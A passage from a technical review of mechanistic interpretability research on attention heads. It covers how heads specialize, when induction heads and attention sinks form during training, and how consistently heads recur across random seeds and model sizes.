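In experiments on a task with four lookups, models did worse on longer lists only if they had fewer than four heads. Yu and colleagues saw a similar threshold in two small models trained on real data, at about 12 heads per layer for finding the passage that answers a query and about 10 for classifying images. No one knows how many lookups those tasks involve, so these results are only suggestive. The theorem also concerns only which weights could exist, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will give each lookup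 its own head, even when there are enough heads.

A study of regression shows what training actually does around such a threshold. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, the prompt contains 40 pairs of an input $x$ and an answer $y$ that depends linearly on $x$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose answer the model must predict. Each head averages the known answers, with weights based on how similar each $x$ is to $x_q$. A trained model uses at least two heads for this, with opposite signs. If $s$ is the similarity and $\omega$ a small learned number, the heads weight an answer in proportion to $e^{\omega s}$ and $e^{-\omega s}$, and the model subtracts one result from the other. Because

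$$e^{\omega s} - e^{-\omega s} \approx (1 + \omega s) - (1 - \omega s) = 2\omega s$$

the constant parts cancel and leave a weight proportional to the similarity, which is what a linear prediction needs.

The researchers then gave the model two regression tasks at once. Each input had six entries, and one task used the first four while the other used the last four. With four heads, the model formed two pairs, and each pair handled one task and ignored the entries irrelevant to it. With three heads, every head worked on both tasks. One was positive for both, one was negative for both, and the third was negative for one and positive for the other. The three-head model still computed almost the same predictions as the four-head model.

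So two models can have nearly the same data and computation, yet the heads are cleanly specialized in one and shared in the other, just because one model has an extra head. This supports the view that a head is not always the right unit, and shows that sharing needn't hurt performance. Sharing probably works here because the heads' outputs are almost linear in the similarities, so three heads can combine to give two separate differences. Finding a maximum and a minimum requires sharp attention to particular items, which a head can't average in the same way.

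With two tasks, the sharing regime occurs only with three heads. For $N$ tasks, the researchers expect it whenever the number of heads is between 2 and $2N$. The arrangement varied between runs even in their small example, and they have no general description of it for larger numbers of tasks.

### Do surplus heads do harm?

Theories of specialization disagree about what happens to heads beyond the number a task needs. In the regression model with one task, two heads are enough. When the researchers trained it with three or four, one sometimes became idle, with both its QK and OV weights shrinking close to zero. The other heads converged to the same predictor as before, so the extra head did no harm.

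In the single-location model, a surplus or badly aligned head adds noise. Suppose a layer has two heads and ten tokens per sequence, and the signal points opposite to the direction the second head responds to. The first head attends only to the correct token. The second gives that token its lowest score and spreads its attention evenly over the other nine. Averaging the two heads gives the correct token a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/18, so the error, measured as the sum of squared differences from the correct weights, is $(1/2)^2 + 9 \times (1/18)^2 \approx 0.28$. The error would be zero if the layer could switch off the second head on this sequence and double the output of the first.

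Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models allow a head to do. The regression heads have trainable OV weights, so if a head is never useful, its output can shrink to zero. A head in the single-location model always contributes its full share. Sagitova and colleagues therefore compared several ways of letting heads contribute less. The results in the table apply when the signal can point in opposite directions.

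| Attention | What changes | Can a head fall silent? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | nothing | no | stays above a fixed minimum |
| Softmax with a learned weight per head | scales each head's output by a constant | only on all sequences at once | stays above a fixed minimum |
| Softmax-1 | adds a constant to the denominator of softmax | yes, when all its scores are low | can approach zero for a very strong signal |
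| Bayes-softmax | divides each head's scores by a total over all heads | yes, when other heads score higher | lowest possible, with one head per possible signal |

A learned weight per head isn't enough, because the same head can help on some sequences and hurt on others. In the example with one constant feature and one flipping feature, softmax and softmax-1 differ only slightly, because the constant feature lets every head point at least partly toward the signal.

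Language models have both remedies, since their OV weights can shrink and attention sinks let heads switch off for particular tokens. The harmful variance in the single-location model is therefore best read as a reason why heads need to be able to switch off, not as a prediction that surplus heads harm language models.

The choice of attention function also affects whether heads have jobs we can describe. On a task built from images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads learned blends of several digits, while each Bayes-softmax head learned something close to one digit. Bayes-softmax heads also tended to align with single features instead of combinations. Sagitova and colleagues did not test Bayes-softmax in a language model, so it is unknown whether changing the normalization would make heads there easier to interpret.

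### What single-layer models leave out

Nearly all of this theory concerns a single attention layer. The single-location model has no residual stream, no feed-forward block and no earlier layer whose output a head could use, so it can't contain induction circuits or backup heads, which need more than one layer. The theory explains how interchangeable heads in one layer come to differ, but it doesn't explain why a job ends up in layer 5 instead of layer 9, and it can't be used to test the claim that removable heads compensate for one another.

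Yu and colleagues conjecture that, in deeper models, the total number of heads across all layers must be at least the number of lookups. Two-layer models trained on an artificial task fit the conjecture. If it holds generally, heads in different layers can split a task between them.

An experiment by Tokui and colleagues shows how much the rest of the network can matter. They repeated the long-text training of their 0.6-billion-parameter models with all the query, key, value and output matrices frozen. This training left the RULER score unchanged for heads with 128 entries, but raised it by 4.0 points for 256 and 7.4 points for 512. Unfreezing the attention matrices added only about 2 points in each case. Wide heads thus helped mainly by letting other parts of the model, such as the embeddings and feed-forward blocks, adapt better to long texts, so a theory in which only the heads learn would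 not explain most of that gain.

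## When specialized heads appear and disappear during training

In solvable models, heads start out alike and then diverge within a short interval. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in real language models mostly by studying induction heads, because the repeated-sequence test works on any model at any point in training. Olsson and colleagues claimed in 2022 that induction heads form in one abrupt change. Later work supports an early, rapid start, but shows that the timing depends on the training settings and that the first induction heads are often not the final ones.

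### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. (Nats are the usual unit of prediction error. An advantage of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average.) Heads with high induction scores appeared during the same period. The training loss curve, which normally flattens steadily, also steepened for a while, forming a bump that occurred nowhere else in the curve and was absent in one-layer models.

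In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". During the change, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it had become more likely to predict "Dursley" again. It also became better at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text.

The two events may have coincided by chance, so Olsson and colleagues also tried to alter the timing of the change. When they gave deeper models the mixed keys that let one-layer models do induction, the improvement came earlier, as expected if induction heads cause it. They still urged caution because they had only about 15 points in training for large models, and a broader ability to combine layers might have formed in the same window. They added that a constant advantage after the change doesn't prove that the mechanism behind it stays the same.

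*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) attributes the abrupt formation of induction heads to interacting parts. It divides induction into five steps, from attending to the previous token to copying the answer, and groups them into three subcircuits. As an invented example, suppose the benefit is the product of the strengths of three parts. When each strength is 0.1, the benefit is 0.001. At 0.5 it is 0.125, and at 0.9 it is 0.729, so steady growth in the parts brings almost no benefit at first and a large improvement later. The training signal for each part is proportional to the product of the other two strengths, which grows from 0.01 to 0.81.

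### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether the date can be known before training starts. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments they varied the batch size $B$, the number of sequences per update, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens per sequence. To date the start of induction, they fitted straight segments to the curve of the best head's induction score and took the first bend. The number of updates before that point was roughly

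$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the denominator is about 2.79 × 73.5 = 205 and the numerator about 574,000, so the equation predicts 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23% but raises tokens by 55%. Across all settings, predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

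For the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the equation predicts that the rise begins after about 390 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens. Xu's measurements roughly agree. The selectivity of the head that becomes Pythia 1B's strongest induction head was 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens, 3.9 at 1.07 billion and 172 at 6.3 billion. This doesn't test the equation on an unseen model family, since Aoyama and colleagues had also used Pythia models, but it does show that 2.5 billion tokens is not a universal threshold. The equation would give similar dates for Olsson and colleagues' models, as they observed, if those models shared the same batch and context sizes.

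When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of text chunks containing a repeated pair of tokens, induction scores climbed faster and ended higher, but the point at which they began to climb did not shift significantly. They tested only a handful of settings, so they could have missed a modest shift. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

They then trained 60 models on artificial text with controlled repetition. Let $P_A$ be the share of positions where a token A returns after an earlier A B, and $P_B$ the probability that B follows again. The fitted score of the best head reaches one half when

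$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, B must follow A about 37% of the time if A returns at 10% of positions, and about 89% of the time if A returns at only 1%. How reliably B follows A ($P_B$) matters more than how often A returns ($P_A$). Induction heads formed when $P_A$ was 0.1 and $P_B$ was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of completed repeats.

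### Which training texts matter

A sudden change might come from a sudden supply of the right data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample $z$, they estimated how a head's induction behavior $f$ would change if the sample counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta} L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta} f$$

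Here $\theta$ is the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The estimate is large when learning from the sample moves the weights in a direction that strengthens induction. Chen and colleagues computed it for all samples in a training window around the time the heads form.

Retraining the models supported the estimates. Ignoring the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or kept them weaker for a time, and repeating those samples made the heads appear earlier. Ignoring or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples contained a lot of repetition, as in LaTeX, XML, database records and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". In Pythia-14M, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

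But the number and influence of these samples were spread evenly across 100-step intervals, while the induction score rose sharply. Chen and colleagues also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training, and these worked too. Induction scores still rose when they masked a random 95% of the samples in that window. The remaining 5% of a Pythia batch is about 51 sequences, and Aoyama and colleagues saw induction heads form with batches as small as four, which makes this result less surprising. It does rule out the idea that the heads depend on a few irreplaceable texts.

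Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence accumulates steadily until the heads form, and that repetitive samples make them form sooner. The altered models eventually reached similar induction scores, which fits this account. Synthetic samples with the same structure also sped up formation. By the end of the test window, patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model had raised the 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the larger model itself had raised it to 0.521.

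Even when useful samples are spread evenly, a sample's effect can depend on when the model sees it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) models a transition as a shift between two solutions with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The shift adds a term proportional to $\pi_1\pi_2$ to the influence between two samples. This product is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. In a small network trained on a hierarchy of living things, the sample "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. In language models, the influence of delimiters and repeated patterns also changed suddenly around known transitions.

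The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues tested whether samples from other periods are useful when moved into the window in which the heads form, but not whether the same samples would have been equally useful much earlier or later.

### Induction heads first, sinks later

Attention sinks also appear during training, and researchers sometimes treat both developments as one. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu tracked both in three models. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, a mixed text collection. Xu lists OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B as trained on DCLM, which is web text. The table gives the first checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model reached a milestone.

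| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

Attention sinks and induction heads develop separately. In the two DCLM models, half of all heads became sinks only after 11 to 21 times as many tokens as induction took to appear. In Pythia, the first sinks and the induction heads both appeared between the checkpoint at 1.1 billion tokens and the next one, so their order is unknown.

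All the dates are upper limits, because a milestone can fall anywhere between two checkpoints. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier. Xu separately checked other Pythia checkpoints and found a head with a selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, well above the threshold of 50. Pythia's first induction head therefore formed at least 4 billion tokens before the date in the table for three heads.

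Sinks spread at different speeds in the three models. In OLMo, their share was zero at 52 billion tokens, 7.4% at 117 billion and 70.3% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp transition and describes the growth in Pythia and OLMoE as gradual. Pythia went from 10.9% at 6 billion tokens to 46.1% at 80 billion and 57.8% at 300 billion. OLMoE went from 3.5% at 20 billion to 42.2% at 104 billion and reached 69.9% at 838 billion.

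The contrast between OLMo and OLMoE depends partly on how training tokens are scaled. OLMo gained 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or about 0.43 points per billion. OLMoE gained slightly more per billion, about 0.46 points, between 20 and 104 billion tokens. OLMo's jump stands out because Xu spaces checkpoints by ratio, and OLMo's token count little more than doubled during the jump, while OLMoE's grew fivefold during its gain. The number of heads above a threshold can also jump without any single head changing abruptly, since many heads may gradually cross the threshold at about the same time.

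The first two layers had no sink heads at any checkpoint in any of the three models. Sink heads appeared first in the middle layers and spread outward. At 117 billion tokens, OLMo's layer 4 (counting from zero) had 9 sink heads out of 16, and layer 2 had none. By the next checkpoint, layer 2 had 11. Xu suggests that a head can use a sink only after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. This can't be true of all transformers, because the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B is in the first layer and attends to the opening marker most of the time.

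### Heads join and leave the induction circuit

The number of strong induction heads settled early, but the set of heads did not. Xu screened every head at every checkpoint and compared the first set to pass, $E$, with the final set, $F$, using the overlap

$$J = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

The overlap between the early and final sets of heads was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE. OLMoE's final set has four heads, and its overlap would fit an early set of five, with two of the seven distinct heads in both sets. With so few heads, one more or one fewer changes the overlap a great deal, but it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the selectivity threshold from 30 to 100.

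Overlap can be low even if no heads leave the early set, as in OLMo, where heads only joined it. In the other models, leading heads also became much less selective. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia, a head with a selectivity of 164 fell to about the threshold, and a head that had not qualified at first reached 113.

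The number of heads that passed the stricter sink screen grew during training from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no sink head stopped being one at any threshold. Some other types of specialized heads did appear and disappear, especially heads in OLMoE that attend to their own position.

An early checkpoint is still useful for finding the final heads. At 0.3 to 2% of training, Xu's screen had already found two thirds of them. But it also picked up heads that would not be in the final set, and a researcher can't tell which ones from that checkpoint.

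Other studies also find that heads gain and lose roles during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracks heads that help recall facts. The set of general-purpose heads stayed close to its final composition throughout training, but for heads tied to specific answers, the overlap with the final set was only 0.2 even at the second-to-last checkpoint. This may partly reflect heads near a cutoff that qualify at one checkpoint and fail at the next. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), individual heads in the circuit for Mary-and-John sentences changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Membership was usually more stable in larger models, though it sometimes shifted considerably late in training.

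When a model grows by duplicating its own layers, late heads can also develop from copies of early ones. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads in the final version of one such model. Most came from copies of early induction heads that then trained further. Two had started with low induction scores and developed the behavior later.

### Removing heads that have changed jobs

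A head that no longer attends like an induction head may still support induction. To test this, Xu zeroed heads that had stopped attending this way and measured how often the model completed a random pair of tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Role at the end of training | Effect when first formed | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads | sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
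| OLMoE: all former induction heads | mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: layer 10, head 2 | sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: layer 6, head 1 | duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: layer 3, head 15 (never an induction head) | duplicate-token head | – | −3.2 |

Former induction heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered for this task, but the layer 6 head that had become a duplicate-token head still did. A duplicate-token head attends from the current token to that token's earlier occurrence, one position before where an induction head attends. Xu concludes that the head moved to a different step of the same circuit.

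The head in the last row supports this reading. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never attended like an induction head, yet removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.48 for random heads from the same layer. Screening for the induction pattern therefore misses some heads that induction depends on. But ablation doesn't show how the duplicate-token heads help. Xu did not trace which later heads use their output, and the usual two-step circuit works without them.

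At the end of training, the intact models completed only about 4 to 5% of pairs, so Xu compared each removal with four to eight random controls. A more serious limitation is that only OLMoE had heads that moved from induction to duplicate detection, and each model comes from a single training run. All the tests use random tokens, so the timing might differ for repetition in ordinary text. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, but the paper lists nine for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

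### Measuring differentiation through the loss

Screens like Xu's can find only jobs that a researcher has already thought of. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked heads without naming their jobs first, by estimating how precisely training has to set each head's weights.

Hold the rest of the model fixed, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of settings of one head's weights, near the trained ones, that change the loss by less than $t$. The head's coefficient is

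$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

If the loss rises with the square of the distance in $k$ directions and is flat in all others, $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{k/2}$. Halving $t$ then divides the volume by $2^{k/2}$, so $\lambda = k/2$. The coefficient is 5 for a head with 10 such directions and 20 for a head with 40. It is higher when the loss depends more on the exact weights.

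Wang and colleagues varied one head's weights at a time around their trained values and computed a coefficient from the average rise in loss. They tracked each head's coefficient throughout the training of a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no feed-forward layers. The heads' curves began alike and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the jobs that the researchers had identified separately, such as attending to the previous token or doing induction. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many common phrases had higher coefficients than heads with simple rules.

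The method also separated the model's two induction heads, which looked like duplicates. Their coefficients were almost identical at the end of training, but when Wang and colleagues measured the loss on computer code alone, one head had a clearly higher coefficient. Ablating that head most harmed predictions on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the examples most affected by ablating the other head were less tied to syntax. Even in this tiny model, the two heads had formed several thousand steps apart.

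Other heads changed function during training. Around step 8,500, first-layer heads stored simple phrases on their own. By step 50,000, some of these phrases had moved to the second layer, and the first-layer heads were passing information to heads there. One second-layer head came to depend on this information to match nested brackets. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing only the part of the first-layer output that this head reads. The replacement worsened predictions for nested brackets from about the point in training they expected.

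The theory behind the coefficient assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training. The coefficient's true values in transformers are unknown, so Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the estimates rather than their size. The coefficient can show that two heads differ and when they began to differ, but researchers still need attention patterns and ablations to find out what each head does.

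### What specialization means when jobs move

Each test of specialization examines one set of weights, so its result holds only for that checkpoint. Head 1 in layer 6 of OLMoE was an induction head after 20 billion training tokens and a duplicate-token head after 5,117 billion. The model could do induction throughout, but different heads carried it out at different times.

The head is still a meaningful unit, because induction in the final models depended on a few particular heads. But a claim about a head needs to specify the point in training it applies to, and knowing that a model has induction heads is little help in predicting which heads they will be after more training.

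If sink heads are easier to remove than other heads, the share of removable heads probably depends on how long a model has trained, as well as on its size and design. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from zero at 52 billion training tokens to 81% at 1,350 billion. A head that does nothing for a task at the end of training may also have been essential to it earlier, as Pythia's three former induction heads were.

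It is less clear whether a model needs its early specialized heads to develop later ones. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help function-vector heads develop, and the heads descended from copies in Kapl and colleagues' model show one way an early head can shape later ones. But Chen and colleagues' models reached similar final induction scores even when their induction heads formed late. A direct test would be to switch off the early induction heads partway through training, keep them off, and measure whether other heads take over their function and how much longer that takes.

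## Whether the same heads appear across random seeds and model sizes

A head's function can change within a single training run, and it could change more with a different seed or a larger model. Whether "the same heads" appear again depends on what has to match. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates several kinds of correspondence, including function, timing and position. For example, induction heads might match in function and timing but not position if they form after about the same number of tokens in every run, but in layer 5 of one model and layer 7 of another. Even heads with the same function can distribute their attention differently on a given text.

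### Matching heads before comparing them

Head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The heads' weights are also hard to compare, because two runs can store the same information along different directions of the residual stream. If two models split a text into the same tokens, their attention patterns can be compared directly, because each entry measures how much one position attends to another and the positions are the same in both models.

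Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, built a score on this fact. They take one run as the anchor and compare each of its heads $i$ with every head $j$ in the same layer of another run $n$. Let $a_i(p)$ be the anchor head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, written out as one long vector, and $b_j^{(n)}(p)$ the pattern of the other head. The similarity of the two heads is the cosine between these vectors, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

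$$s_{ij}^{(n)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{a_i(p)\cdot b_j^{(n)}(p)}{\|a_i(p)\|\,\|b_j^{(n)}(p)\|}$$

The stability of head $i$ is its similarity to the best match in each other run, averaged over the $N-1$ other runs:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_j\, s_{ij}^{(n)}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example with two runs and two heads per layer, the similarities might be as follows.

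| | Other run, head 1 | Other run, head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, head 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Anchor, head 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Comparing heads by number would give 0.20 and 0.70, which misses the close match between head 1 of the anchor and head 2 of the other run. The score gives 0.90 and 0.70, but both matches use head 2 of the other run. If each head could be matched only once, the best pairing would give 0.90 and 0.60. The score can therefore overstate how much of a layer recurs.

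### Attention patterns in 1,210 training runs

Bali and colleagues applied the score to 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, trained with one of two optimizers. The researchers trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, one per optimizer, which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens. The main set of prompts contained 100 short texts.

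In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the end. The other deep models had a similar dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Heads moving to another layer don't fully explain the dip. When Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in the whole model, scores rose only slightly, and some rise was expected because each head had more candidates. Most best matches were still in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighboring ones. The gap was somewhat larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in those with 16. This may be partly chance, because the best of 16 candidates is likely to be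 a closer match than the best of 8.

### Similar patterns without a shared job

The score can be high even for heads that do different things. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. On a text of $T$ tokens, they agree only at the first two positions, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second token's previous token is the first. Their similarity is therefore $2/T$, which is 0.40 on five tokens and 0.04 on 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the drop may come from this effect of prompt length on the score.

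Attention sinks can raise the similarity score between two heads at any length. If both heads give 80% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 20% to entirely different tokens, their similarity is about $0.64/0.68 = 0.94$. Yet the 20% may be all that matters for their function, because the first token often contributes almost nothing to a head's output.

Bali and colleagues' own results suggest that patterns shared among heads affect the comparison. When they compared heads within each layer of a single model, those in early and late layers closely resembled one another, while those in the middle layers were the most distinct. A head that resembles all its neighbors is easy to match in another run. The middle layers may therefore score low because their heads are more specialized rather than because training is more random there. Subtracting a head's average similarity to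 non-matching heads would help separate these explanations.

The score also depends on the prompts. Ordinary short texts contain few repeated phrases, so the score mostly compares what induction heads do when they find no repetition. Even a perfect score would cover only the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends but not what it copies. Bushnaq and colleagues' small model had heads in one layer that attended to the previous token but seemed to copy different information from it.

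These limits weaken the study's warning that reported circuits may be specific to one training run. Low stability means that a particular attention pattern doesn't recur, but a model from another run may perform the same function with a different pattern or divide it differently among its heads.

### Weight decay and stability

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation across layers was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small, and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer models. The correlations in the two-layer models are all exactly 1 or −1, but they aren't evidence because any two points lie on a straight line. These results led Bali and colleagues to test whether limiting the growth of weights makes heads more stable.

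They compared Adam, a common optimizer, with AdamW, which adds decoupled weight decay. If $u$ is Adam's usual update to the weights $\theta$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, AdamW computes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta u - \eta\lambda\theta$$

AdamW uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The decay is "decoupled" because it doesn't pass through Adam's rescaling of the gradients. With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them. Stability rose only a little in shallow models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity hardly changed, so two training methods with similar perplexity can differ in how closely their heads recur.

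Weight decay is standard in training large language models, so the AdamW results are more relevant. But the gain doesn't necessarily mean that more functions recur. Smaller query weights bring attention scores closer together, so softmax spreads attention more evenly. Two heads that attend equally to all earlier tokens have a similarity of 1 even if their outputs differ. If AdamW also made heads within the same layer more alike, that would suggest flatter attention explains part of the gain.

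### Comparing heads with the residual stream

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it. This would help to explain how runs with different heads make similar predictions, and it would suit the view that the head is the wrong unit to study. The two figures come from different measures, though. For the residual stream, they recorded how similar each pair of inputs is inside one run, in a matrix $K$, and did the same for another run, in a matrix $L$. After centering both matrices, they computed

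$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high when inputs with similar representations in one run also have similar representations in the other. It ignores rotations of the residual stream, whereas the head score compares patterns entry by entry, so a CKA of 0.9 does not show greater stability than a head score of 0.7. The residual stream also retains each token's starting vector, which can make two runs look similar even if their heads do different things. A fairer test would also apply CKA to the heads' outputs.

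The study's claim that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers has weaker support. Bali and colleagues zeroed each head of the anchor run, measured the rise in perplexity, and, within each layer, correlated that rise with the heads' stability. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a trend toward negative values in later layers. With eight heads per layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

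### The same time but different layers

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to make seeds easier to compare. With the originals, this gives ten seeds per size, each with 154 saved checkpoints. Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers varied. On two science tests, agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, two runs with this kappa give the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

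In these models, the seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences, so a difference in heads between runs could come from either. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs also had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, which matters when comparing heads across runs.

Trott used nine seeds of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to study previous-token heads, which the paper calls 1-back heads. A head's score is its average attention to the preceding token on ten English stories:

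$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

In every model, the highest score rose at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), with most of the increase between steps 512 and 2,000. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared interval is better evidence than the correlations. Checkpoints in that interval are about a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing could go unnoticed.

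The position of these heads was much less consistent. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token was generally weaker in later layers, but no single depth was typical. Trott measured only attention, so the results don't show how much each model relied on these heads.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found that heads that help settle the meaning of an ambiguous word developed at a similar point in training across seeds, but not always in the same layer. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", which indicates that "lamb" means the meat, not the animal. Across nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. At the end of training, the head that attended most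 to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and layer 4 in the rest.

These may be largely the same heads that Trott found. The informative word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would score highly. In the original 14-million-parameter run, Rivière and Trott separated the two words with a phrase such as "kind of". One of the two leading heads then attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to the informative word. They did not repeat this test on the other seeds, so the heads that recur there could be attending to the previous token rather than disambiguating.

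### Different heads for the same task

Ablation can show more directly whether a function recurs in different heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model, with eight layers of 16 heads each, from six seeds on simple children's stories. Some stories stated a secret code and later asked for it, and all six runs learned to retrieve it. Xu's ranking selected four heads in the first layer in one run, run A, and four to six heads in the last three layers in each of the other five.

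Removing the four heads from run A cut its accuracy from 99.5% to 17.3%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 94.1%. In run B, removing four heads from the last two layers cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%. Both runs developed the same function but relied on different layers for it. Run B also did better on harder versions of the task, reaching 66% compared with 33% for run A. Xu mentions one optimizer setting for run A but not for run B, so the runs may differ in more than their seed.

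Xu also removed four first-layer heads from run B, choosing those with the same numbers as run A's four. Accuracy fell to 25.1%, and Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16, so the two runs would be very unlikely to share the same set by chance. Run B may instead depend on its first layer as a whole. Xu did not remove other first-layer heads from run B as a control.

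### From small models to larger ones

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), the main early study of model size, traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Induction heads, name movers, copy-suppression heads and heads that continue a sequence (from "Thursday" to "Friday", for instance) mostly appeared after 2 to 10 billion training tokens, regardless of model size.

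Models from 160 million parameters upward solved the Mary-and-John task in much the same steps. Some heads detected the repeated name, others used this information to steer the name movers away from it, and the name movers copied the remaining name. However, heads that detect duplicate tokens took part in the larger models but not in the 160-million-parameter one. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia, where they lowered the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lowered the score of the right one.

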